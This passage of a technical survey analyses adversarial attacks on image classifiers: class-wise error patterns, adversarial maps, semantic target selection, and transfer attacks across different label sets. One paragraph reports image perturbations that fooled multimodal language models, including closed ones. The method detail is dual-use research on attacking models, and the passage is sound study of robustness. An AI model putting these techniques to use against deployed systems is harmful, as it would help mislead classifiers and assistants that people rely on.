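Suppose the cosine is 0.8 for cat and dog and −0.8 for cat and truck. The lengths are then 0.63 and 1.90, so a perturbation can close the gap to truck three times as fast as the gap to dog. The gaps in the running example are 1 for dog and 4 for truck, which puts dog 1.6 away and truck 2.1 away. Truck is the harder target only because its score starts much lower.

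Attacks on ordinary networks nearly always succeed, which is another reason their blocks are less visible. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, attacked two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with a budget of 0.03. The ordinary network misclassified 94.1% of images, and the standard deviation of its per-class error rates was only 4.7 points. The adversarially trained network misclassified 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points.

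When almost every attack succeeds, success rates can't differ much between classes. The adversarially trained network's error rates also varied by 17.8 points between classes on unaltered images, so the attack did not create the unevenness. These figures compare only the total error rates of source classes, which can be high whether or not the errors stay within a group.

Other adversarially trained networks show the same concentration of errors. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) averaged the confusion matrices of many robust CIFAR-10 networks and found that only a few cells had large values. Of the 10,000 test images, attacks fooled all of the 17 most robust networks on 2,471 and none of them on 3,319. Much of the pattern must therefore come from the images and labels the networks share.

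### Backgrounds can create groups

Images of different classes can share a background. Tian and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the 1,000 cat photographs with plain white and repeated the attack. The number of cats classified correctly rose from 262 to 403, and the number labelled "dog" fell from 254 to 136. But the number labelled as vehicles rose from 97 to 155, including an increase from 34 to 76 for planes. Vehicle labels now made up 26% of the errors, twice their previous share.

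In another experiment, they added coloured backgrounds to MNIST digits, with some digits sharing a colour, and trained a network on attacked images. At a budget of 0.5, attacks mostly made the network confuse digits with the same background colour. The colours had almost no effect on accuracy after ordinary training, so a designer who checked only accuracy could easily overlook these groups of digits. A feature that two labels happen to share in the training data can therefore make them easier to confuse, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

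### A map with a forbidden distance

If attacks tend to produce nearby labels, one might try to list all the possible confusions in advance. Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, claim that an attack can only turn a class into one of its neighbours on an "adversarial map". The version that worked best is built as follows:

1. Link each image to its nearest neighbours in feature space. In the paper's notation, this is the space of the network's inputs, so the network affects the map only through the labels it predicts.
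2. Count the links on the shortest path from an image in one class to an image in another, and average these counts for each pair of classes. This is the "hopping distance" $d$.
3. Average the hopping distances over the dataset to get the "forbidden distance" $F_d$.
4. Connect two classes on the map if the distance between them is at most $F_d$.

Suppose the hopping distance from cat is 2 for dog, 5 for ship and 6 for truck, and $F_d$ is 4. The map then connects cat only to dog, so Pan and colleagues would conclude that no attack can turn a cat into a ship or a truck.

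Their lemma depends on the assumption that an attack from class $s$ to class $t$ is possible exactly when

$$d(s,t) \le F_d.$$

Pan and colleagues argue by contradiction, supposing that an attack reaches a class that isn't a neighbour. That class must lie within $F_d$ by the assumption, and the map connects all classes within $F_d$, so the class is a neighbour. The logic is valid, but the assumption already contains the conclusion, and they don't derive the assumption from how a network computes its scores.

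The assumption also can't be true at every perturbation budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $L_\infty$ budget of 1 lets an attacker replace a photograph of a cat with any photograph of a truck. Pan and colleagues write that the maximum distance depends on the type of attack, but they calculate $F_d$ from the training data and keep it fixed while raising the budget to 2.0.

They tested the map with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes only one step along the gradient. The attack was untargeted, so it was never aimed at a distant class. In one example, the classifier labeled a frog as a deer at a budget of 0.1 but as a frog again at 0.2. Every perturbation allowed at 0.1 is also allowed at 0.2, so the attack at 0.2 missed an error that was within its budget.

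Across four networks, the average hopping distance between the original and wrong classes stayed below $F_d$ at every budget. But some individual attacks could still have exceeded $F_d$. For example, if nine errors have a distance of 1 and a tenth has a distance of 11, the average is 2.

The map did better at predicting which errors were common. Its four most susceptible labels accounted for 99.9% and 94.4% of the errors on two CIFAR-10 networks. They accounted for only 64.8% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 55.3% on MNIST, where four of the nine wrong labels would cover 44% by chance. Pan and colleagues found that attacks on MNIST could produce almost any class. A map like this may help a defender anticipate weak untargeted attacks, but it gives no guarantee against a targeted one. In the resolution study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, targeted attacks succeeded for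 every pair of labels.

### Choosing easy and hard targets by meaning

In *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025) tested whether the meanings of labels can predict which targets are easy or hard to reach. For each ImageNet label, they used four measures of similarity to choose the most similar and least similar other labels as targets. Three of the measures came from CLIP and the language models BERT and TinyLLAMA. Each model turns a label's name into a list of numbers, and the cosine between two lists gives the similarity of the labels.

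The fourth measure uses WordNet, the hierarchy of concepts from which ImageNet takes its labels. If $c$ is the most specific category that contains both $a$ and $b$, their Wu-Palmer similarity is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{depth}(c)}{\mathrm{depth}(a)+\mathrm{depth}(b)}.$$

It is 1 if the labels mean the same thing and lower if they share only a very general category.

Filus and Cruz-Duarte attacked three ImageNet networks (MobileNetV2, EfficientNetV2-B0 and ResNet50V2) with five methods. Three were FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The other two were the momentum iterative method (MIM), which carries part of each step into the next, and SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. The table gives the share of attacked images classified as the chosen target, averaged over the three networks.

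| Attack | Nearest target, CLIP | Farthest target, CLIP | Nearest target, WordNet | Farthest target, WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 19% | <1% | 19% | 3% |
| SPSA | 26% | <1% | 28% | 5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 34% | 4% | 33% | 13% |
| MIM | 98% | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| PGD | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Similarity greatly affected how often the first three attacks produced the intended label, but made almost no difference for PGD. With the targets CLIP rated least similar, FGSM still changed the labels of about 91% of images, but fewer than 1% received the intended label.

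The Carlini-Wagner attack probably ran with restrictive settings here, since Carlini and Wagner's own version succeeded on all images. PGD reached most of the distant targets, so the other attacks' low success rates on those targets reflect the limits of their searches.

A success rate of nearly 100% also doesn't show how perturbation size differs between targets. In the resolution study, some targets took much larger perturbations than others, but the study didn't rank them by how close they were in meaning to the original label. Ranking targets this way and recording the smallest successful perturbation for each would test the effect of semantic distance better than counting successes.

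Attacks on the nearest targets succeeded about equally often when the targets were selected using CLIP or WordNet, averaging 55.3% and 55.6% over all five attacks. The averages were lower with TinyLLAMA (45.9%) and BERT (47.7%). For the farthest targets, the average was 43.8% with WordNet, compared with 39.2% with CLIP, 39.9% with TinyLLAMA and 40.7% with BERT. Filus and Cruz-Duarte explain that WordNet gives many distant labels exactly the same similarity, so the selection among them is partly arbitrary.

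They also compared the labels' weights inside the vision networks. By this measure, the nearest targets chosen using CLIP and WordNet were closer to the source label than those chosen using BERT and TinyLLAMA. Similarity in meaning may therefore predict an attack's success mainly to the extent that it matches how the network arranges the labels.

### When semantic distance predicts difficulty

Semantic distance helps predict which label an untargeted attack will produce. It also helps predict whether a targeted attack will fail when the search is weak, or when the network is adversarially trained and the budget is small. It doesn't help much in predicting whether a strong targeted attack on an ordinary network will succeed, because nearly all such attacks do.

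Even untargeted attacks sometimes produce distant labels. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) gives two examples in which DeepFool changed a network's answer to a label whose Wu-Palmer similarity to the original was only 0.35 or 0.46. The images had similar visual patterns despite their different meanings. Such cases were uncommon, since labels with similar features in a network are usually also related in meaning.

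Some target labels are hard to reach from any source label. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used CLIP to compute perturbations that work on many images, and tested them on five CIFAR-100 networks. Attacks aimed at "bicycle" succeeded on 85% to 96% of images, depending on the network, but attacks aimed at "road" succeeded on only 15% to 27%. The study suggests that networks recognise some classes by colour or other coarse features that a small perturbation can't easily imitate. If so, the difficulty comes from the target's features rather than its distance from the source.

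The newest measurement covers models that describe images in words instead of choosing from a list of labels. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered images so that these models would describe a chosen target image. The attacks succeeded on average 86% of the time against six open models and 75% of the time against six closed ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

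For all 12 models, the CLIP similarity between the original and target images was slightly higher in successful attacks than in failed ones. For the closed models, it averaged 0.475 in successful attacks and 0.466 in failed ones. Jia and colleagues call this a descriptive association and don't claim that greater similarity causes success.

Part of the difference may come from the scoring. GPT-4o compared the model's descriptions of the altered and target images, and an attack counted as a success if their similarity was at least 0.5. If the original image already resembled the target, the descriptions could be similar even when the attack had done little.

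## Attacks between models with different label sets

In a transfer attack, an attacker who can't see inside a classifier (the victim) computes a perturbation on another network (the surrogate) and tries the altered image on the victim. Most tests of these attacks use two networks with the same labels, so the attacker can raise the target label's score on the surrogate. But if the victim has a "snake" label and the surrogate has "lizard" but not "snake", the surrogate has no "snake" score to raise. It may still compute features that raise the victim's "snake" score, such as scaly skin, and a perturbation that adds them might make the victim return "snake".

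### Moving features instead of scores

Two networks with different labels can't have matching class directions in their final layers, so any similarity that helps an attack transfer has to lie in the features. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, therefore attacked the surrogate's intermediate layers. At each chosen layer $\ell$, they trained a small extra classifier to estimate the probability that the layer's features came from an image of the target class. Let $u_\ell$ be the features of the original image, $v_\ell$ those of the altered image, and $p_\ell(v_\ell)$ the estimated probability for the altered image. The attack maximises

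$$\sum_{\ell} \lambda_\ell\Big(p_\ell(v_\ell) + \eta\,\frac{\|v_\ell-u_\ell\|_2}{\|u_\ell\|_2}\Big),$$

where $\lambda_\ell$ and $\eta$ are fixed weights. The first term makes the features look like those of the target class, and the second moves them away from their original values. An earlier version, in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020), used only one layer.

The table shows the share of attacks that reached the target, using a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a DenseNet-121 as the victim and a budget of 16/255. In the last column, the feature attack also includes the ordinary loss for the target label.

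| Labels | Output layer only | Five feature layers | Features and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 1,000 in both | 3.0% | 38.6% | 57.9% |
| 15 each, 10 in common | 11.7% | 61.9% | 63.1% |
| Surrogate 1,000, victim 15 | 3.3% | 45.5% | 36.3% |
| Surrogate 15, victim 1,000 | 0.9% | 12.2% | 12.6% |

In the second row, the two networks had no training images in common. Even their shared labels covered different things, so "bird" included magpies for one network and robins for the other.

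Adding the output loss raised the success rate by 19 points when the labels were the same, but lowered it by 9 points when the surrogate had 1,000 labels and the victim had 15. The boundaries between the surrogate's labels apparently helped little against a victim that divides images differently. The rates in the last row may be low because a surrogate with 15 broad labels learns too few fine details, as Inkawhich and colleagues suggest. A victim with 1,000 labels also has many more labels that can outscore the target.

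### Related classes as stand-ins

These attacks aimed only at labels that both networks had in some form. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, removed the overlap altogether. Their attack on the label "snake" works like this:

1. Show the victim some unaltered images from each of the surrogate's classes and record its answers in a table, the correspondence matrix.
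2. Find a surrogate class whose images the victim often labels "snake", such as lizards. This class is the stand-in.
3. Use the surrogate to perturb an image until its intermediate features resemble those of a lizard.
4. Give the altered image to the victim and check whether it returns "snake".

The first step requires only one-time access to the victim's predicted labels. The matrices looked similar for victims of different designs. A person might guess most of the strong matches, so an attacker could perhaps skip the first step.

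For two of the three test environments, the experimenters combined 150 ImageNet labels into 30 classes of five and gave half of the classes to the surrogate and half to the victim. Test 1 splits similar classes between the two models, such as small vehicles and large vehicles. Test 2 is harder because the surrogate has all the dogs, while the victim has all the cats and road vehicles. The table shows some of the results at a perturbation budget of 16/255, averaged over six victims.

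| Target | Stand-in | Test | Any wrong label | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier or retriever | Spaniel | 1 | 75.4% | 69.2% |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 1 | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | 1 | 69.8% | 56.5% |
| Large vehicle | Train | 2 | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| Spider | Insect | 2 | 55.7% | 44.4% |
| Weasels and relatives | Monkey | 2 | 58.9% | 24.3% |
| House cat | Spaniel | 2 | 59.7% | 22.5% |
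| Clothing | Musical instrument | 1 | 42.5% | 8.9% |
| Fungus | Crab | 2 | 55.7% | 8.8% |
| Fungus | Fruit | 2 | 51.7% | 5.6% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1 | 59.9% | 2.1% |

An attacker can therefore force a label that the surrogate doesn't have, at least when the surrogate has a suitable related label. The result in the first row is somewhat inflated because either of two labels counted as a success.

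Attacks targeting clothing and fungus succeeded less than 10% of the time with every stand-in tested. But an attack can fail because of the stand-in rather than the target. Attacks targeting large vehicles succeeded 65.3% of the time with small vehicles as the stand-in, but only 2.1% of the time with boats. That is below the 4.3% expected if the boat attack's errors had been spread evenly over the victim's 14 wrong labels.

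Boats had looked promising in the correspondence matrix, but the victim has no label for them and may choose "large vehicle" only because its other labels fit even worse. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that a strong match in the matrix isn't sufficient for a successful attack. They also think it is necessary, but they tested only strong matches, so their results can't confirm this.

The original image also affects the success rate. The attack targeting "snake" succeeded for 84% of monkey pictures but only 32% of clothing pictures, though monkeys were not the easiest starting point for every target.

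In the third environment, the surrogates had the 1,000 ImageNet labels and the victims had the 365 Places365 labels. Success rates averaged 44% for the eight pairs with the same label on both sides and 26% for the other 12, whose labels were only related. But a shared label was neither necessary nor sufficient for a high success rate. Attacks on "campsite" using mountain tents as the stand-in succeeded 59.5% of the time, while attacks on "barn" using barns succeeded only 20.9% of the time. ImageNet's labels are for objects and Places365's are for scenes, so the same word may correspond to different features.

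### Targets described in words

The attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* needs no stand-in, because its surrogate, CLIP, accepts any label written as text. It computes a single perturbation to add to every image. The perturbation should move CLIP's representation of an image in the direction from the original label's text to the target label's text, and less toward the victim's other labels. Random rotations, shifts and blanked-out patches keep the perturbation from relying too much on the details of CLIP.

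The attacker needs the names of the victim model's labels, but not its training images or outputs. Leaving out the names of the other labels cut the success rate on ImageNet ResNets from 77.6% to 20.4%. Paraphrasing the names lowered the rate by at most five points, so the attacker needs to know roughly what the labels mean, but not their exact wording. CLIP's training captions cover most everyday things, so this is a weaker test of a missing label than the one with stand-ins.

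Success rates differed greatly between targets. These are for CIFAR-100 with a budget of 32/255, four times the usual one.

| Victim | Tiger | Motorcycle | Cup | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 87.0% | 82.4% | 65.3% | 14.6% |
| VGG | 80.5% | 87.1% | 75.8% | 26.5% |
| Vision transformer | 95.2% | 90.2% | 97.9% | 93.1% |
| Swin transformer | 95.2% | 92.5% | 96.3% | 87.1% |

The study's explanation is that networks recognise the hard targets by colour or other coarse features. This is plausible for a road, which may be little more than a grey band across a tiny picture. But the difficulty must depend on how a particular network recognises roads, since the same perturbation made a vision transformer return "road" for 93.1% of images. The transformers had been trained on other images before CIFAR-100, and the CLIP model in this attack is also a vision transformer, so they may share features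 with it that the smaller networks lack.

Labrador retrievers on ImageNet averaged 23.0%, compared with 69.7% for hens. The study gives the same explanation for the low Labrador figure, but the similarity between dog breeds seems a more likely cause. ImageNet has more than 110 dog breeds, and a perturbation that adds features of a Labrador probably raises the scores of similar breeds as well. "Labrador retriever" was among the victim's five highest-scoring labels for 63.4% of images, so the attack often raised its score a lot without putting it first. The transformers were no easier to fool with this target than most of the other networks.

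Ten volunteers found the perturbations largely visible at a budget of 32/255. Halving the budget to 16/255 cut the average success rate for hens from 69.7% to 30.4%. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks and related defences limited the attack's success rate to between 15% and 30%, even at the larger budget.

CLIP does poorly when a name reveals little about appearance. In a test with photographs of 83 celebrities, one example photograph per person worked better as a target description than the person's name, and four photographs gave a success rate above 90%.

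### A target image instead of a target label

In *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) train a generator network without using labels. The generator takes the image to be altered and one image of the target class, and returns a perturbation. One loss term trains the generator to make the altered image's features match the target image's, position by position, in an intermediate layer of a surrogate model. A second trains the generator's own encoder to find the target's features in the altered image. Neither term refers to a class, so the attacker can later supply a target image of something that wasn't in the training data.

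They also argue that earlier tests of targeted attacks on unknown datasets leaked information about the targets, because the surrogate had trained on the supposedly unknown dataset. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) also used the dataset's correct labels to compute its loss, and *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) used all the dataset's images to learn what the target classes look like. Gonçalves and colleagues find leakage even in *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023), whose attack was meant to work without the victim's data. Such results are weak evidence of how well these attacks would work on a victim whose training data are private.

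Their own ImageNet test doesn't fully avoid the problem. They trained the generator on 200 classes and targeted the other 800. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack produced the target label between 7% and 57% of the time on eight other networks. But the surrogate could also return those 800 labels, so it must have learned its features partly from images of the target classes.

The attacks on seven other datasets are a fairer test, because both the generator and the surrogate were trained only on ImageNet. The table gives results for five of them, with the ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The last column shows about how often an attack would match the requested target if it ignored that target and caused every image to get the same label.

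| Victim's images | Labels | Target reached | Same label for every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11.8% | 10% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 6.7% | 10% |
| House numbers | 10 | 19.3% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 4.0% | 1% |
| Bird species | 200 | 8.4–10.7% | 0.5% |

The results for CIFAR-10 and STL-10 give no evidence that the attacker controlled which label the model chose. For bird species, the rate was about 20 times what a constant label would give, and attacks on car and aircraft models reached between 9% and 21%. ImageNet has many pictures of birds, cars and planes, so the surrogate probably had useful features for these datasets. This explanation doesn't fit the results for house numbers as well.

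When the attacks aimed only at the 800 classes not used in training, two older methods still sent about 30% of their misclassified images to the 200 training classes. The new generator sent about 20% there, as did random noise. The older methods had partly learned to produce particular labels, whereas the generator relied on features from the target image. It worked best when it matched an intermediate layer and worse when it matched the surrogate's output, much like the feature attack of 2020.

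### Hard to reach by transfer and unreachable

A successful transfer attack proves that the target label is reachable within the perturbation budget, but a failed one is only weak evidence that it is unreachable. The perturbation for "road" had to work on every image and came from a model with different features. An attacker with full access to the ResNet could follow its gradient and compute a separate perturbation for each image. Nobody reports such an attack on "road" here, but PGD with full access reached nearly all the distant targets on the ordinary ImageNet networks that Filus and Cruz-Duarte tested.

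Even limited access to the victim model can make a large difference. Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) started from the transferred perturbation and improved it by querying the victim to estimate its gradient.

| Target | Stand-in | Transfer alone | 1,000 queries alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weasels and relatives | Monkey | 24% | 30% | 81% |
| House cat | Spaniel | 22% | 43% | 76% |
| Beetle | Insect | 32% | 33% | 81% |
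| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 65% | 17% | 88% |

Most of the failures in the first three rows therefore occurred because the attack didn't transfer. The study doesn't report the same test for clothing or fungus, so those targets may be hard even for a stronger attacker, or they may only have lacked a good stand-in.

Some attackers see only the victim's predicted label. Starting from the CLIP perturbation cut the average number of queries for one such attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the images needed 12 or fewer. *GuidedRay* (2026) works without a surrogate, but its attacker needs at least one image that the victim already gives the target label. That image can look completely different from the one under attack.

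Adversarial training stops most transfers of this kind. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, Gonçalves and colleagues' generator reached unseen ImageNet targets on 30% of attempts with VGG19 as the surrogate and 44% with DenseNet-121. Against a ResNet-50 trained to resist $L_\infty$ attacks, it succeeded on fewer than 1% with either surrogate. An attacker with access to the adversarially trained network's gradients might still reach some of those labels, and only a proof for that network could rule them out.
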